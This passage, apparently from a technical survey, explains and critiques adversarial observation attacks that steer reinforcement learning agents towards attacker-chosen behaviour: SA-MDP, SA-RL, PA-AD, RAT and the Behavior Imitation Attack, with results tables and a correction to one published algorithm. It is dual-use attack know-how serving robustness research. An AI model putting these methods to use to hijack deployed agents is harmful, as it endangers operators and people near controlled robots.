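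The researchers tested the attack in five Atari games, on agents trained with DQN or A3C. To create a target, they let the agent play for a while, saved the game, took H random actions and recorded the resulting screen. Then they restored the saved game and attacked. They counted an attack as successful if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the target screen. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

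These rates are hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues report none for unattacked agents. Screens a few steps apart look alike, so an unattacked agent may often end up close enough to the target. Distance between images can also miss small but important differences. In Pong, the ball and paddles cover few pixels, so a screen with the paddle in the wrong place may still count as a success. Random actions produced the targets, so the tests do not show whether the attack could bring an agent to a state it has learned to avoid, such as a collision.

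The planning step also assumes that the attacker can make the victim take any action. If the best sequence begins with an action the attacker cannot force, the victim does something else, and the next plan may begin with the same action again. The enchanting attack could therefore get stuck, like an attacker who aims for the impossible left turn.

The same paper includes an attack in which the attacker plans only when to perturb the observation. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, too many to compare, so Lin and colleagues use a rule of thumb. The attacker perturbs the observation only when the victim's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions differ by more than a threshold, and then forces the least preferred action. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps this way reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. A behaviour-targeted attacker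 would need a different rule, because a step that matters for the victim's reward may not matter for the target behaviour.

### Training the attack on a chosen reward

An attacker who can train in the environment does not need to predict future frames. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) placed a second neural network in front of a DQN victim. This network takes the four stacked frames and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the frames before they reach the victim. Because the two networks together map frames to Q-values, the researchers could train them as one network with the ordinary DQN algorithm, using a reward of the attacker's choosing and keeping the victim's weights frozen. Training requires access to those weights, because the gradient must pass through the victim to reach the attacking network. After training,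 each perturbation takes one forward pass.

The researchers tested the method in Pong. The victims had learned to win points, but the attacker received a reward of 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen. In 40,000 frames of normal play, the victims hit this target about 100 times. Under attack, they hit it as often as agents trained from scratch for this reward. The perturbation's L2 norm was at most about 2.8, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 4 grey levels per pixel. The results varied more with larger budgets, and the researchers suspect that training became unstable.

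Tretschk and colleagues also tested a step-by-step alternative. They used agents trained for the attacker's reward as target policies and applied targeted FGSM at each step to make the victim take the target policy's action. Five victims they had trained themselves took the target action at 86 to 95% of steps, and FGSM yielded about as much of the attacker's reward as the trained network did. Three victims released by OpenAI, which had been trained for longer, took the target action at only 49 to 61% of steps. FGSM yielded much less reward with these victims, while the trained network still worked.

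This fits the idea that planning helps most when the attacker often fails to force the chosen action, but the comparison has two weaknesses. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and a longer search might have forced more actions. FGSM's budget was also a tenth of the trained network's. The researchers picked that budget because FGSM succeeded most often with it, which suggests that FGSM overshot at larger budgets.

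### The victim as part of the environment

Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues introduced a general model of these attacks in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is s, and an adversarial policy ν(ŝ | s), which gives the probability of showing the false state ŝ. Under the usual budget, B(s) contains every ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in each value. The model treats the observation as a full description of the state.

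The central result follows from writing out one step. The true state is s and the attacker shows ŝ. The victim takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment then moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Adding up over the victim's possible actions gives the probability of reaching s′:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

If the victim's policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the true state and on what the attacker shows the victim. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment and faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are false observations. The best adversarial policy is the optimal policy of this MDP, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it.

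The attacker's aim enters through the reward. To minimise the victim's return, the attacker receives −r whenever the victim receives r. A behaviour-targeted attacker uses a reward for the target behaviour instead, and the transition rule stays the same. The optimal value of a state then satisfies the usual equation:

V̂(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_{s′} p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) [r̂(s, ŝ, s′) + γV̂(s′)].

A robot with two states, depot and shop, shows how this differs from forcing a target action. The attacker wants the robot to be at the shop. From the depot, the robot can take the road, which always gets it there in one step, take a footpath, which gets it there 75% of the time, or wait. The target policy takes the road. The budget allows the attacker to show one of two false observations, x or y:

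| Shown at the depot | Road | Footpath | Wait | Chance of reaching the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 |

At the depot, an attacker who tries to match the target policy shows x, because the robot is three times as likely to take the road with x as with y. An attacker who solves the new MDP shows y. If the best available observation at the shop keeps the robot there 90% of the time, and the robot otherwise returns to the depot, then in the long run the robot is at the shop 75% of the time with x and 87.5% with y. Showing y is the better attack, even though it makes the robot match the target policy's action less often at the depot.

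In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit the reduction to the 2020 paper and turn it into a practical attack. Russo and Proutiere had proposed a related method in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). Qiaoben and colleagues describe both methods as learning a mapping from true states to false ones.

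Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a small grid. The agent's policy is a table rather than a neural network, and without interference the agent always reaches its goal. The attacker may shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The optimal adversarial policy makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly, so its total reward falls without limit. An agent can therefore be easy to steer even if its network has no flaws, because its policy depends on its exact position.

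The reduction requires the victim to react only to its current input. An Atari agent also stores three earlier frames, which the attacker may have altered, so the state of the new MDP has to include those frames. Some agents use a recurrent network, which carries a memory of the whole episode. Zhang and colleagues gave the adversarial policy a recurrent network too when they attacked such agents. If the victim keeps learning during the attack, the transition rule changes and the reduction no longer holds.

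For a finite MDP, standard methods find the best adversarial policy in time polynomial in the number of states. With n states and at most k allowed false observations in each, one round of value iteration evaluates at most n²k terms. The hardness results for forcing a single action are consistent with this because they define problem size by the number of inputs and units in the network, and the number of possible observations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A single 84 × 84 frame with 256 grey levels can take about 10^17,000 different values, too many to list. For anything larger than a small grid, attackers therefore train a network to approximate the best adversarial policy, without a guarantee that the result is optimal.

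### Learning which observation to show

The attack of Zhang and colleagues, known in later papers as SA-RL, applies the reduction directly. The adversarial policy is a neural network that maps the true state to a perturbation, which the attacker clips to the budget. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the attacker records the state, the perturbation, the next state and the negative of the victim's reward, which serves as the attacker's reward. The attacker then trains the network with PPO, a standard algorithm, to increase that reward. The attacker never uses the victim's weights or even its actions, but must run the victim many times and know its reward at each step.

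The researchers attacked four simulated robots that had learned to move forwards. For comparison, they used random noise and four earlier attacks, two of which are in the table below. One changes the victim's action as much as possible at each step. The other, Robust Sarsa, trains a function to estimate the long-term value of the victim's actions and uses it to choose perturbations. The table shows the victims' average return over 50 episodes.

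| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The negative returns are the most informative result. Robust Sarsa could make Ant and HalfCheetah stop, but SA-RL made them move backwards. Moving backwards takes a coordinated series of actions, and an attack that only makes each action as wrong as possible isn't designed to produce one.

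Zhang and colleagues also gave SA-RL more attempts than the other attacks. For each victim, they trained 100 to 200 adversarial policies with different settings and reported the strongest, compared with 30 value functions for Robust Sarsa. Choosing the strongest attack makes sense in a safety test, but a tester who trains only one or two adversarial policies should expect weaker results. Even with 100 or more attempts, SA-RL sometimes missed a better attack. Against an ordinary Walker2d agent with a recurrent network, Robust Sarsa cut the return to 1,259 and SA-RL only to 1,523. This is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their attack.

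SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every value in the observation, which means 111 values for Ant and 28,224 for an Atari agent. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) presents PA-AD, which splits the problem between a director and an actor. The director is a network that learns by reinforcement learning which way the victim's policy should change, for instance towards "right" and away from "left". The actor uses the victim's weights to solve for an observation within the budget that changes the policy in that direction. For an Atari agent, the director outputs at most 18 numbers, one per action.

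PA-AD also differs from planning actions and then forcing them, because its director learns from the results of the actor's best attempt. If pushing the victim towards "right" has little effect, the director can learn to push it another way. In the robot tests of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, PA-AD reduced the victim's reward more than SA-RL in most cases, with the clearest advantage on Ant. It also learned faster and depended less on its settings. The paper recommends SA-RL for attackers without the victim's weights when the state has few values, and PA-AD for attackers who have the weights.

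### Training a harmful policy first

The attack of Qiaoben and colleagues returns to the order that Lin and colleagues used, with the plan first and the forcing second. In the first stage, the attacker trains a policy in the environment with the victim's reward reversed, ignoring the victim entirely. In the second, the attacker perturbs each observation so that the victim's action probabilities come as close as possible to those of the harmful policy. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

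D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. P is the attacked victim's policy and Q the harmful one. PGD with ten steps, or FGSM, finds the perturbation. Any other target policy could take the place of the harmful one, so the method also serves a behaviour-targeted attacker.

Qiaoben and colleagues attribute the advantage of this approach to a different assumption about the victim's future behaviour. An earlier method, the critic attack, pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest value according to the victim's own Q-function. Those Q-values are calculated as if the victim will play normally from the next step on, so a single step towards a cliff looks almost harmless because the victim would simply walk back. The researchers call this assumption pessimistic, since it supposes that the attack will achieve little afterwards. Their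 own optimistic assumption is that the victim will keep following the harmful policy, which makes the first step towards the cliff as bad as the fall.

They compared the two methods on DQN agents in four Atari games, with the same budget and ten PGD steps for both. The table shows average scores over five episodes.

| Game | No attack | Critic attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 9,402 | 158 | 14 |
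| Pong | 20.5 | −19.7 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 96 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 150 | 7 |

The critic attack alone removed most of the score, and the planned policy lowered it further, to almost nothing. The difference was smaller for other victims. A PPO agent in Space Invaders scored 166 under the two-stage attack and 172 under an untargeted attack without planning.

The two-stage attack also brought three of the four simulated robots to a lower return than SA-RL did. On Hopper, the return fell to 112, compared with 637 under SA-RL. SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, where it lowered the return to −658, compared with −315 under the two-stage attack. The two-stage attack uses the victim's weights and SA-RL doesn't, so these results don't show whether planning actions works better than planning false observations. In Atari, the harmful policy trained for only a million steps, compared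 with 10 to 40 million for the victims.

The optimistic assumption is reasonable only if the budget is large enough for the victim to imitate the harmful policy closely. With a small budget, the attacker may start the victim on a long route to disaster that it never completes, when a smaller harm was within reach. Qiaoben and colleagues prove an upper limit on the victim's return, but it is far too loose to rule this out. One of its terms is

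2γC √(β/2) / (1 − γ)²,

where β is the largest KL divergence at any state and C measures how much return a single departure from the harmful policy can add. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, which would be very close imitation, this term is about 1,400 times C.

### RAT: a target learned from preferences

SA-RL can use any reward and the two-stage attack can use any target policy, but someone has to write the reward or supply the policy. RAT, Bai and colleagues' attack, learns both the reward and the policy from judgements about which of two short clips better shows the desired behaviour. It trains three networks together: an intention policy that serves as the target policy, an adversarial policy, and a weighting function that determines which states matter most.

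Each clip is 50 steps long. From the judgements, RAT trains a reward model that gives every step a score r̂. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 0 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)),

where R₀ and R₁ are the total scores of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 3, the model predicts that clip 1 wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the judgements. The intention policy then learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much of this reward as it can.

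The adversarial policy learns to make the attacked victim act like the intention policy. Its loss is

L = average over states s of h(s) · D_KL(π_victim(· | s̃) ‖ π_intention(· | s)),

where s̃ is the false state and h(s) is the weight of the true state s. The victim sees s̃ and the intention policy sees s. With the KL divergence this way round, the loss is large when the victim often takes actions that the intention policy almost never takes. Suppose the intention policy passes an obstacle on the left or on the right with probability 0.49 each, and drives into it with probability 0.02. A victim that always goes left has a divergence of 0.7, and one that always drives into the obstacle has a divergence of 3.9. The attacker can therefore settle for whichever good action is easier to cause.

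This loss still compares one action at a time, so the weights are meant to account for longer-term effects. While the intention policy trains, it also learns a Q-function for the desired behaviour. RAT periodically uses this Q-function to evaluate the attacked victim's actions, and adjusts the weights so that the next update of the adversarial policy improves them. In effect, a state gains weight if closer imitation there also leads to higher Q-values. Bai and colleagues prove that training converges under certain conditions, but not that the victim then behaves as intended.

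In the training episodes, the attacked victim controls the robot up to a randomly chosen step, and the intention policy controls it for the rest. The adversarial policy can therefore train on states that belong to the desired behaviour before it can bring the victim to them. SA-RL collects data only from the attacked victim, so it receives no reward for an open drawer if the victim never starts to open one. Bai and colleagues blame this gap between the collected data and the desired behaviour for the low success rates of SA-RL and PA-AD in many of their tests.

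They tested the attacks on a simulated robot arm with eight tasks and a budget of 0.1. The attacker wanted the arm to handle an object far from the intended place in one set of tests, and to do the opposite of the task the victim had learned in the other. The table gives success rates for RAT and for versions of SA-RL and PA-AD that received the true reward instead of a learned one.

| Task | RAT, other place | SA-RL, other place | RAT, opposite task | SA-RL, opposite task | PA-AD, opposite task |
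|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 87% | 76.5% | 99% | 8% | 9.5% |
| Door unlock | 97% | 11% | 98.5% | 8% | 3% |
| Window open | 72.5% | 30% | 77.5% | 15% | 15.5% |
| Window close | 72.5% | 99% | 99% | 63% | 38.5% |
| Drawer open | 97.5% | 100% | 85.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Drawer close | 76% | 57.5% | 92% | 81% | 88.5% |
| Faucet open | 84% | 63.5% | 81.5% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Faucet close | 91% | 66.5% | 96% | 7% | 19% |

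PA-AD's success rate never exceeded 4.5% when the target was another place. PA-AD uses the victim's weights, as RAT does, so access to the weights alone does not explain RAT's success. PA-AD's success at minimising reward evidently does not carry over to making a robot arm perform a specific task.

The comparison on opposite tasks is less certain because the paper is inconsistent about which reward SA-RL and PA-AD received. According to the main text, they received the true reward of the target task, but according to the appendix, they received the victim's reward. If they were trained to reduce the victim's reward, their training would not have specifically favored performing the opposite task, so their low rates would be unsurprising.

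Bai and colleagues also removed parts of RAT one at a time and measured the success rate again.

| Task | Full RAT | Without weighting | Without mixed episodes | Without intention policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open (other place) | 99.1% | 91.3% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
| Drawer close (other place) | 80.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Faucet open (opposite) | 84.4% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| Faucet close (opposite) | 95.1% | 94.1% | 59.1% | 13.0% |

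RAT's success depends mostly on the intention policy and the mixed episodes. The weighting function, which takes up much of the paper's mathematics, clearly helped on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the attack did better without it. A tester who wants a simpler version could drop the weighting function first.

Another experiment used Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recordings and choose each action by continuing a sequence of past states and actions. Under attack, a simulated cheetah ran backwards or did a kind of push-up, and a two-legged walker balanced on one foot or seemed to dance with one leg raised. Bai and colleagues present these results as pictures, without success rates or a random-noise control. The pictures show that such behaviour is possible, but not how reliably the attack produces it.

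RAT is flexible, but the attacker needs the victim's weights because the gradient of RAT's loss passes through the victim's network. The attacker also needs an environment where the victim can run and the intention policy can control the robot directly. Developers have all of this when they test an agent or use RAT to train a more resistant one, but an outsider rarely would.

The attack also succeeded more often with more judgements. When the target was to open a drawer at another place, the success rate rose from 66% with 3,000 judgements to 97% with 9,000. For the opposite faucet task, it rose from 70% with 1,000 to 95% with 5,000 and then stopped improving. At five seconds per judgement, 9,000 would take a person twelve and a half hours.

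In the robot-arm tests, a program stood in for human judges by comparing total rewards from an existing formula. An attacker with that formula could train the target policy directly, without any judgements. No one has yet measured how well RAT works with real people's judgements on behaviours that no formula describes.

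## Learning the attack from demonstrations

In the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), which Yamabe and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, the attacker supplies a few recordings of the desired behaviour, then trains an adversarial policy by feeding false observations to the running victim. Unlike RAT, BIA does not need thousands of judgements to learn the target behaviour or access to the victim's weights. It combines the SA-MDP reduction, which treats a fixed victim as part of the attacker's environment, with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour.

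### The attacked victim as one policy

In true state s, the adversarial policy ν shows the victim a false state ŝ, and the victim's policy π then picks an action. Together they act as a single composite policy, which maps true states to actions:

π∘ν(a | s) = Σ_ŝ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ).

The attacker looks for the ν that minimises D(π∘ν, π_tgt), where the divergence D measures how much the two policies differ and is zero when they behave identically.

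The victim and the budget limit which composite policies are possible. In the depot example from the previous section, the robot takes the road with probability 0.3 if the attacker shows x and 0.1 if the attacker shows y. Showing x half the time and y the other half gives a composite policy that takes the road 20% of the time, takes the footpath 40% of the time and otherwise waits. No mixture takes the road more than 30% of the time, so the attacker cannot reduce the divergence to zero if the policy to be imitated always takes the road.

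An attacker with the victim's weights could reduce D by following its gradient through π. BIA's attacker uses a method from imitation learning instead.

### Imitation with a discriminator

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to give the recorded action in each recorded state. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) notes that behavioural cloning usually needs a lot of data, because small errors take the learner to states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more errors. Targeted PGD has a similar weakness, since it also treats each step separately.

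Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, compares whole patterns of behaviour. It uses the occupancy measure

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

which is the discounted number of times that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy.

Matching occupancy measures also makes the attacker plan ahead. Suppose the target policy takes the road to the shop and then stays there. Showing x at the depot makes the robot take the road more often, but showing y keeps it at the shop 87.5% of the time instead of 75%. Over a long run, a robot following the target policy would spend nearly all its time at the shop, so y gives the closer match.

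To measure the difference, GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator d(s, a), to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Training adjusts d to maximise

E_learner[log d(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − d(s, a))].

The learner receives a reward of −log d(s, a), so it gains by producing pairs that look like the expert's. The best possible discriminator is

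d*(s, a) = ρ_learner(s, a) / (ρ_learner(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a)).

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives this formula with the learner and expert swapped. If the learner produces a pair three times as often as the expert, d* is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If it produces the pair a third as often, d* is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The reward therefore pushes the learner towards pairs that the expert produces more often than the learner does.

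### From discriminator to reward

BIA puts the composite policy in the learner's place and the target policy in the expert's. The paper's Theorem 5.1 covers any divergence of the form

D(π∘ν, π_tgt) = max_d { E_{π∘ν}[g(d(s, a, s′))] − E_{π_tgt}[f(d(s, a, s′))] },

where each E is an expected discounted sum over an episode, f is convex and g is concave. For GAIL, g(d) = log d and f(d) = −log(1 − d). Let d* be the discriminator that attains the maximum. The theorem states that

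argmin_ν D(π∘ν, π_tgt) = argmax_ν E_ν[R̂(s, ŝ, s′)].

The right-hand side is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's actions are false states. The next state follows the transition rule p̂ of the SA-MDP reduction, and for any ŝ within the budget the reward is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) g(d*(s, a, s′)) / Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

This is the average of −g(d*) over the actions that could have taken the victim from s to s′. False states outside the budget receive a large negative reward.

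Only the first term of the divergence depends on ν, so with the discriminator d* fixed, the attacker minimises the expected sum of g(d*). This is the same as maximising the expected sum of −g(d*), so −g(d*) can serve as the attacker's reward. Zhang and colleagues' reduction then applies, with this reward in place of the negative of the victim's reward.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because d* depends on ν. Suppose some ν makes the victim match the target exactly. The two occupancy measures are then equal, so d* is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns a reward of log 2. With this constant reward and episodes of equal length, every adversarial policy earns the same return, including one that leaves the observations unchanged, although only a perfect match minimises the divergence. Ho and Ermon avoid such ties by adding an entropy term, which rewards randomness in the learner's policy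 and makes the best policy unique. The BIA derivation omits this term.

For a closely related objective, Ho and Ermon give a gradient formula in which the learner improves by holding the current best cost function fixed, taking a small step and then recomputing the cost function. BIA alternates between updating the discriminator and the adversarial policy in the same way. This gives each update a sensible direction, which is enough to justify the method, but it does not guarantee that training ends at the best attack.

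### The training loop

With GAIL, one round of BIA works as follows:

1. The adversarial policy reads the true state s and proposes a false state, which the attacker moves into the budget if necessary.
2. The victim acts on the false state ŝ, and the environment moves to s′. The attacker stores s, ŝ, a and s′.
3. After a batch of steps, the attacker updates the discriminator to separate the stored pairs (s, a) from those in the recordings.
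4. The attacker gives each stored step the reward −log d(s, a) and updates the adversarial policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Training the attacker doesn't require passing gradients through the victim. The attacker's reward is calculated from the action the victim took, rather than by averaging over possible actions as in the theorem, but it is the same on average. The discriminator takes the true state as input because, if it took the false one, it could identify the attacked victim from the perturbations alone, even when the victim's behaviour matched the demonstrations.

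The published listing has a minus sign before the term for the recordings in step 3, which conflicts with the GAIL objective on the same pages. With the minus sign, training would push d towards 1 for both kinds of pair and every reward towards zero. A reimplementation of the attack needs a plus sign there.

For recordings that include actions, Yamabe and colleagues used the variant of GAIL from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which is designed to need fewer environment steps and reduce bias in the reward. The bias arises partly because the reward −log d is never negative, so a learner can collect more by prolonging the episode, even if it imitates the expert badly. This matters for a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls.

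BIA also became much weaker when the discriminator and the adversarial policy learned at badly matched speeds. The researchers searched five learning rates for the adversarial policy and six for the discriminator, up to 30 combinations, and kept the models with the highest return on the target task. Selecting models this way requires the target task's reward function, which BIA's attacker is not supposed to have. A real attacker could instead select them by watching whether the window closes, but the published results come from an attacker who knows somewhat more than the method's description suggests.

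### Recordings without actions

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) applies the same idea to recordings that contain only states. The discriminator d(s, s′) takes two successive states as input, and training tries to make each transition occur as often as it does in the recordings. The attacker's reward becomes −log d(s, s′). Neither the recordings nor the training data need to include actions, so the attack works in the no-box setting, where the attacker sees only the victim's inputs.

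Leaving out actions makes little difference if the agent's action can be inferred from the next state, but it matters more when outcomes are random. In the depot example, the footpath gets the robot to the shop 75% of the time and the road always does. Whenever the robot arrives, the two recorded states are the same for both routes. The discriminator can tell the routes apart only by how often the robot fails to arrive, which takes more data to estimate.

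Yamabe and colleagues suggest that an attacker can prepare recordings simply by performing the desired behaviour several times. In their experiments, however, the recordings came from a policy fully trained on the target task. The experiments did not include recordings made by a person steering the arm, which would probably be less consistent.

### Opposite tasks for a robot arm

The main experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 39 numbers in each state and four in each action. Yamabe and colleagues chose five pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a window. For each pair, they attacked a victim trained on one task to make it perform the other. Changes to the standardised states were limited to ε = 0.3. BIA learned from 20 recorded episodes of the target behaviour, and each test covered 50 episodes.

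The other attacks used more information than BIA. Targeted PGD used the victim's weights and the target policy. SA-RL and PA-AD learned over whole episodes from the target task's true reward, and PA-AD also used the victim's weights. The table gives average returns on the target task. For these results, BIA learned from recordings that include actions. The last column is BIA's normalised score, which is 0 for random noise and 1 for the target policy.

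| Target task | Target policy | Noise | PGD | PA-AD | SA-RL | BIA | BIA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window close | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,255 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 0.84 |
| Window open | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 493 | 506 | 566 | 0.06 |
| Drawer close | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 3,768 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 0.97 |
| Drawer open | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,607 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 0.18 |
| Faucet close | 4,754 | 897 | 1,092 | 1,241 | 3,409 | 3,316 | 0.63 |
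| Faucet open | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,420 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 0.52 |
| Handle press | 4,546 | 1,865 | 1,994 | 4,726 | 4,625 | 4,631 | 1.03 |
| Handle pull | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 2,065 | 3,617 | 4,268 | 0.94 |
| Door lock | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 763 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 0.45 |
| Door unlock | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,295 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 0.69 |

Averaged over the ten tasks, the normalised score is 0.63 for BIA, 0.57 for SA-RL, 0.40 for PA-AD and 0.15 for PGD. When the recordings omit actions, BIA's average falls only to 0.60. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this small drop to Meta-World's predictable transitions, so the drop may be larger in an environment with more randomness.

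Success rates show how often the arm completed the target task.

| Target task | Noise | PGD | PA-AD | SA-RL | BIA, with actions | BIA, states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window close | 0% | 8% | 82% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Window open | 0% | 8% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Drawer close | 22% | 68% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drawer open | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faucet close | 0% | 0% | 4% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
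| Faucet open | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Handle press | 2% | 16% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Handle pull | 0% | 6% | 70% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Door lock | 0% | 4% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Door unlock | 0% | 0% | 62% | 68% | 64% | 62% |

BIA and SA-RL both succeeded in 58% of episodes on average. This supports the main claim for BIA, that recordings can replace a reward function with little loss of success. The equal averages don't show that BIA is the stronger attack, and SA-RL was clearly better on window closing. The faucet-open task again shows that return can be misleading, since BIA scored 0.52 but succeeded in only six of 50 episodes.

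### Why some targets fail

Yamabe and colleagues report that every attack did relatively badly on window-open, drawer-open and door-lock. They attribute this to a larger difference between the state-action distributions of the victim and the target policy, but do not report measuring it.

The paper's results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The victims' returns without an attack almost exactly match the target policies' returns on the opposite tasks, so each pair of tasks evidently uses the same two policies with their roles exchanged. Any symmetric measure of the distance between those policies, including the divergence that GAIL minimises, is therefore the same in both directions. Yet BIA scored 0.84 when it tried to make the window-opening agent close the window and 0.06 when it tried to make the window-closing agent open it. The corresponding scores for the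 drawer were 0.97 and 0.18.

The gap between the two directions may come from differences in the actions each victim can produce. An agent trained to close a drawer may never have learned to pull on the handle, so perhaps no observation within the budget makes it pull, whereas an agent trained to open a drawer may also have learned pushing movements. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Random noise closed the drawer in 22% of episodes, which suggests that an arm moving near an open drawer sometimes shuts it by accident.

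State standardisation may matter too, because the researchers computed it from each victim's own training. The same ε can therefore allow a larger shift in the position of the hand or the drawer for one victim than for the other.

To check the first explanation, a tester could take states from the target's recordings and use the victim's weights to search for perturbations that make the victim take the recorded actions. If the search fails at the same point in every recording, such as when the arm first has to pull, the action required at that point is probably the obstacle. Bai and colleagues report that RAT made differently trained victims open a drawer, so the task itself can be induced.

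### Does planning explain the gap?

Yamabe and colleagues say that PGD performs poorly because it optimises each step independently and ignores future decisions. However, its loss also stayed high at several points during an episode.

Planning helps only when the attacker cannot force some of the target actions, so it can be the explanation only if the loss is high. But a poor search would also produce a high loss, and PGD's small steps make a poor search plausible.

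The comparison between attacks does not settle the matter. PA-AD plans over whole episodes using the victim's weights and the true reward, but it made the victim close the faucet in only 4% of episodes and lock the door in only 4%. On the faucet-open task, PGD had a higher return than both SA-RL and PA-AD, though none of the three opened the faucet. Looking ahead was evidently not enough in these cases. On window opening, BIA beat PGD by 51 points, which is well within the variation to expect from 50 episodes.

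Planned attacks still did better than PGD on most tasks, and on some tasks PGD did worse than BIA even with a budget more than 30 times as large. A direct way to test whether planning causes BIA's advantage would be to train it with a discount factor of zero, so that the adversarial policy maximises only the immediate reward. If BIA's success rate stayed the same, planning would not be the cause. Yamabe and colleagues do not report this test.

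### Recordings, budgets and other environments

On the window-close and drawer-close tasks, BIA worked nearly as well with four recorded episodes as with 20. The window-open and drawer-open tasks don't show how much data the attack needs, because BIA almost never succeeded on them even with 20. The researchers expect more random environments to require more recordings.

At the larger budgets tested, up to 0.5, BIA's returns on the two closing tasks nearly reached the target policy's.

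The quality of the recordings also mattered. For closing a window, recordings from target policies with returns of 3,389 and 4,543 led to attack returns of 3,298 and 3,962, as expected from a method that copies behaviour. The drawer-close task fit this pattern less closely. Recordings from a policy with a return of 3,480 led to an attack return of 4,252. This result contradicts the paper's statement that BIA never exceeds the target policy's return.

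The experiments on half-trained robots, in which the target policy had the same task as the victim, used the MuJoCo physics simulator. The last two columns of the next table show how much of the gap between the undisturbed victim and the target policy each attack closed.

| Robot | No attack | Target policy | PGD | SA-RL | BIA | Gap closed by PGD | Gap closed by BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
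| Ant | 3,027 | 4,574 | 3,975 | 4,681 | 4,423 | 61% | 90% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,178 | 3,688 | 2,823 | 4,023 | 3,602 | 43% | 94% |
| Hopper | 1,405 | 3,513 | 1,673 | 3,056 | 3,198 | 13% | 85% |

PGD did much better on Ant than on most Meta-World tasks, probably because the victim and target already made similar movements. SA-RL achieved higher returns than BIA on two robots. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA disturbs the victim's gait even when the victim is already running in the right direction, because the attack is designed to make the victim's movements match the target's. They did not measure how closely the movements matched, so the returns cannot confirm this explanation.

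The image experiments show BIA's clearest limitation. They use MiniGrid, a small maze where the agent must reach a goal, and the target policy again has the same task as the victim. One set of victims learned from coordinates and another from colour images.

| Maze and input | No attack | Target policy | SA-RL | PA-AD | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, coordinates | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
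| 16 × 16, coordinates | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 8 × 8, images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 16 × 16, images | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

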